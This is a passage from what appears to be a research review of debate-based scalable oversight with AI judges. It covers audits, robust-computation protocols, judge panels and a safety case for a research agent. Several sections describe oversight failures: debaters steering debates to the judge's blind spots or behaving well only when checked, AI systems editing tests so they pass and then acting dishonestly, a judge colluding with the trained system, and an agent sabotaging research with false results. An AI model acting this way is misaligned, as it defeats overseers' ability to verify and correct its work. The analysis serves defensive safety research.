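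The model's accuracy still affects how noisy the reward is. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/256. If the model disagrees with people on 1% of leaves, averaging the noise from the corrections down to that size takes about 12,500 debates and 620 human answers. At 0.1% disagreement, it takes about 1,250 debates and 62 human answers.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) similarly uses random audits to estimate human labels from model verdicts and a few human answers. People labelled 5% to 15% of the items. The method's error guarantee held even when all the model judges failed together on about 8% of items, because the guarantee depends on the random choice of items to audit, not on the judges.

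Debates have to be drawn for human checking after they end, or the debaters could behave well only when a person will check. The draw also has to include verdicts that nobody doubts. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains why standard methods fail when people label only selected cases. A developer who sends people only the close calls will never see the judge's confident mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a small change that preserved a response's content made a model judge prefer that response to the one people preferred.

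#### Which questions to audit

An audit of ordinary questions can miss errors that are common in debates. Suppose the judge model gets one ordinary leaf question in 10,000 wrong, but trained debaters steer half of their debates to questions it gets wrong. A sample of 382 ordinary questions would contain no errors 96% of the time. The developer would then conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 128, even though half of the verdicts in debates would be wrong. By checking ten leaf questions from the debates, the developer would almost certainly find an error.

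*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a shift of this kind in models that judge whether a chatbot's output is harmful. Many judges came close to random guessing on outputs produced under adversarial attack, and high scores on standard validation data didn't predict which judgements would hold up. Debaters trained against a judge put similar pressure on it. They also keep changing, so an audit's results apply only to the debaters that produced the sampled questions, and the developer has to keep auditing throughout training.

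Even a perfect audit measures disagreement with people, who can be wrong themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The correction above would leave such mistakes in the reward.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater and let a verifier question a single prover, which may be dishonest. This can't work for every computation, because the verifier has to check all of the oracle's answers if the result depends on every one of them.

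They therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change later questions, so the definition compares each later answer with the oracle's own answer to the question actually asked.

For example, if 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the majority survives any 16 changes, so ε is about 16%. The three-level tree from the earlier error calculations survives any 4,912 changes among its 970,299 leaves, so its ε is about 0.5%.

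One of their protocols works as follows.

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
2. It gives a short proof that it knows a record with this fingerprint in which the computation ends in yes.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to its own oracle O and rejects if any answer differs from the record.

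If the right answer is no, a record that ends in yes must have wrong answers in more than a fraction ε of its entries. The random sample misses all of them at most 13.5% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. For ε = 1%, each run requires 200 answers from O, even if the computation involves a million questions.

Chen and colleagues prove four versions. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

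| Version | Answers needed from O | Dishonest provers it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, all questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | All |
| Robust computation, questions in k rounds that depend on earlier answers | k/ε | All |
| Robust computation, with cryptography | 1/ε | Those limited to polynomial time |
| Any computation, if O is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Those limited to polynomial time |

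In the last version, the verifier needs only one answer, but that answer is the polynomial's value at a random point, which generally doesn't correspond to any question in words. A database can be extended to supply such values, but a person can't supply them, and a language model's verdicts have no known polynomial form.

#### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with developers' ability to save and restore an AI model's state. The verifier saves the prover's state just after the prover has fixed its record, and restores that state before each request for an entry, so the prover can't adapt one reply to the others.

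The main theorem gives a protocol that always accepts a correct output from an honest prover and accepts a wrong one with probability at most 1/3, even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. Sampling the oracle takes about 1.8/ε answers, or 180 for ε = 1%. After one-time preparation, the verifier's work grows with 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, but barely with the size of the computation. The guarantee fails if the prover has outside storage that survives the reset, such as a file that it can write to and read later.

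The experiment's oracle is a trained model, a rebuilt version of the classifier that judged the 2018 digit game. The computation gives the classifier many different six-pixel views of one image and checks whether most of its answers match a proposed digit. With 67 million views, the verifier needed a median of only 80 answers from the classifier to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. The prover's work took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

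The protocol certifies the classifier's majority answer. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images on which that majority was correct and fairly large, so the experiment didn't test images that the classifier usually gets wrong. On those images, the protocol would certify the wrong digit just as reliably. They also point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority by sampling about as many views itself, without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions.

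#### Errors in the verifier's own oracle

Both sets of published theorems allow for wrong answers in the prover's record but assume the verifier's oracle is correct. Robustness can also protect against a model judge's errors, although neither paper proves this.

Suppose a computation is ε-robust when people answer its questions, and the model O′ disagrees with people on a fraction α of them. If α is at most ε, running the computation with O′ gives the human result. A dishonest record that leads to a different result must disagree with people on more than a fraction ε of its entries, and therefore with the model on more than ε − α. Checking 2/(ε − α) entries against the model works as well as checking 2/ε against people. In the example with 66 supporting papers, a model that misjudges six of the 99 papers raises the number of checks needed from 13 to 20.

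These errors can be independent or share a cause, because the definition depends only on how many there are. If the computation fixes its questions in advance, the prover can't steer it towards questions the model gets wrong. But if later questions depend on earlier answers, the limit α has to hold for every set of questions that a dishonest prover could produce by giving false answers.

For the three-level tree, the model would have to misjudge fewer than about 0.5% of the 970,299 leaves, and the honest prover would have to answer all of them. Li and colleagues note that these protocols assume an explicit computation that everyone fixes at the start, whereas recursive debate builds its tree of subclaims as it goes. Chen and colleagues say that tasks nobody knows how to specify are an open problem.

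If people serve as the oracle, an honest prover has to predict their answers. A prover that mispredicts 1% of them would pass 200 checks only 13% of the time, so the verifier would have to tolerate a few mismatches. A prover with direct access to a model judge doesn't have to predict the judge's answers.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposed a protocol to protect a debate from errors whose location nobody knows. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it under two extra rules.

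1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured on an agreed distribution of questions.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite errors on any such fraction of questions.

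The rules work the same way for a model judge. If the model disagrees with people on at most a fraction ε of the distribution, Bob can mark those questions and restore the human answers, so Alice can't win with a false claim through the model's errors. But true claims have to hold up despite both the model's errors and Bob's replacements, which together can affect up to 2ε of the questions.

With unlimited computing power, Bob could try every permitted set of replacements until one beat Alice. He wouldn't need to know which answers were wrong, and he could even share the judge's misconceptions. A trained model can't search that widely. Irving thought intuitively that something meaningful could still be proved for limited debaters, but he wasn't confident.

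Bob can't write down a verdict on every possible question, so the proposal uses a saved copy of him, called Cliff, as the classifier. The verifier asks Cliff whether to reject a question, then resets him so earlier questions can't affect his answer. Testing him on random questions from the distribution shows whether he rejects too many. Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, a problem the post doesn't solve.

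One commenter raised a more basic objection, using questions about whether computer programs halt. The questions that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob could reject every useful answer. Similarly, in ordinary debates, if the distribution covers 10,000 topics equally and ε is 0.1%, Bob can mark ten whole topics, including the one under debate. Measuring ε on the leaf questions of the current debate would prevent this, but the developer would then need to limit the model's errors within each debate instead of across all debates.

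It is also unclear how to set ε. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise it until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate. If the judge is a model, a random audit would give the developer a better starting point.

### Proof checkers, tests and measurements

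Some leaf questions need no judgement. A proof checker can decide whether a formal proof is valid, a test can show what a program returns for a given input, and an instrument can take a reading. If every leaf were like this, the theorems would apply without assuming anything about how well a model imitates people.

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the sentence under debate. Buhl and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which a debater defines the same term differently in different subclaims. Every leaf could then pass its check even though the whole argument was invalid. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

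The debaters must also be unable to change the check. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the test cases so that the tests always pass. In some cases, the systems then behaved dishonestly on tasks unrelated to programming.

Mechanical checks on only some leaves may help less in a debate than they do on a randomly chosen leaf. If the checks settle three quarters of the leaves and the model misjudges 3% of the rest, a random leaf has a 0.75% chance of a wrong verdict, just under the worst-case limit of 0.8% for the protocol of Li and colleagues. But a debater who benefits from the model's errors has an incentive to lead the debate to the remaining quarter, where the error rate is 3%.

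### Panels of judges from different developers

A panel that votes is another oracle, so the theorems apply to its majority verdict as they do to a single model's. Whether that verdict is closer to human judgement depends on how the members' errors overlap. If each of three judges is wrong on 1% of questions, the majority could be wrong on anywhere from none to 1.5% of them. The rate would be about 0.03% if the errors were independent, but the errors of judges from different developers are far from independent.

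*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that AI outputs will be more correlated than human ones because models share weights, data and training processes. Using models from several developers avoids shared weights, unless one company has built on another's model, but the models will still share much of their data.

A more cautious rule accepts only unanimous verdicts and sends the other questions to people. With Kohli's panel of nine, people would have had to answer 681 of the 1,000 questions, and about 29 of the accepted verdicts would still have been wrong. That is 2.9% of all the questions, well above the 0.8% limit.

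Training makes the problem harder, because debaters who need a majority will learn the arguments that fool most of the panel. The panel can still reduce the amount of human auditing needed. Human answers are most useful where panel members disagree, provided that the developer also audits a random share of the unanimous verdicts.

### Reading the judge's weights

The ρ^d lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for recursive debate assumes that the protocol can get information about the judge's answers only by querying the judge.

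Suppose a checker asks at most m leaf questions. The proof shows that there is a set of leaves whose answers, if changed, would reverse the main answer, and that the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at any of them. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε for both the original and the changed answers therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, that is 63 questions.

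The limit holds even when the checker has the full tree and an honest Bob, so getting below it would require another way of learning about the judge. Li and colleagues point to classical results such as IP = PSPACE, in which a verifier gains a great deal from having the computation written out. They doubt this could work for human judgement because the verifier would essentially have to "read the code" behind it.

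A model judge has something like code, because its developer has the weights and the calculation from a question to a verdict is an explicit series of arithmetic steps. Chen and colleagues use a theorem by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that covers such computations. A prover can convince a verifier of the result, and the verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the longest chain of dependent steps, but only slowly with the total number of steps. This requires neither an honest opponent nor a robustness condition.

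If the judge is a model, the theorem could in principle certify the outcome of a whole tree of its verdicts at once. This would help most with fragile arguments. Random checks are unlikely to find the one false statement in the obfuscated argument with 1,024 statements, but the certificate would cover the judge's verdict on all of them. The verifier would have to process the model's weights once, and the computation would need a regular structure.

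The prover would still have to run the model on every leaf, so the method can't handle trees that are too large to write out. If the tree is small enough, a developer could simply run the judge on all of it. The certificate would be more useful to someone with much less computing power, such as an outside auditor who wants to confirm that a company ran its judge as promised.

Such a proof would also certify only what the model outputs. If the judge always answers that an expedited passport takes six weeks, the proof would show that the network outputs "six weeks", whether or not that is correct. Examining the weights might help researchers find questions on which the model behaves oddly, but they would need human answers or other evidence to establish that its verdicts on those questions are wrong.

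For the same reason, a model judge can't lower the number of human answers needed in the worst case. In the proof by Li and colleagues, people's answers could change on the critical leaves while the model's stayed the same. Guaranteeing the human result on each question would still take at least 63 human answers, even if the checker could read the model's weights. The audit at the start of this section uses far fewer per debate because it corrects the average reward over many questions and doesn't guarantee the result on any one of them.

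### The judge in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues' safety case shows where a guarantee about the judge would fit in an argument for using a real system. It covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, after which the developer resets the data centre.

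The argument has four main claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The judge matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a computation, M, that would explore every argument and counterargument and consult a judge at the end of each branch. They need M's answers to be mostly true, which requires good human input. Because a model simulates that input, they ask for separate evidence about the people and about the simulation.

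For the people, they suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. They list three weaknesses in the evidence from these trials: nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, the results may not carry over to subjects without checkable answers, and people may have biases that researchers haven't discovered.

Their main concern about the simulation is that it could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. The simulation doesn't have to be superhuman, so they expect that tests could show it can't scheme in this way. Such tests wouldn't rule out ordinary mistakes, because a judge that can't deceive anyone can still share a misconception with the debaters or accept a trick that they discovered in training.

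A developer would therefore also have to measure how often the model disagrees with people on the leaf questions that trained debaters reach, and compare that rate with the limit for the protocol in use. The error thresholds derived earlier, such as one leaf in 1,024 in the example of prover-estimator debate without an audit correction, are a partial guide to how low the rate must be. The developer would have to keep measuring while the system is in use, because the third claim depends on further debate training with the same kind of judge.

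Experiments with model judges so far provide only part of this evidence. Elasky and colleagues say they tested "a narrower prerequisite" of the safety-case argument, which is whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in subjects with checkable answers. Their results were positive, but the accuracy may not carry over to other subjects.

The safety case also depends on how correlated errors are across debates. Before using a paper, the developer holds several debates about it and requires a favourable result in all of them. Suppose a single debate clears a false paper 10% of the time. Five independent debates would all clear it only once in 100,000 cases, but if all five share the same blind spot and so reach the same result, they would still clear it 10% of the time.

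The fourth claim has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 is harmful on average, and sabotage requires at least five harmful actions. If the harmful actions occur independently, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. If a blind spot in the judge instead lets through ten harmful actions in every tenth run, the average is the same, but 10% of runs contain enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues' calculation therefore requires the distribution of errors across runs, not just the judge's average error rate.
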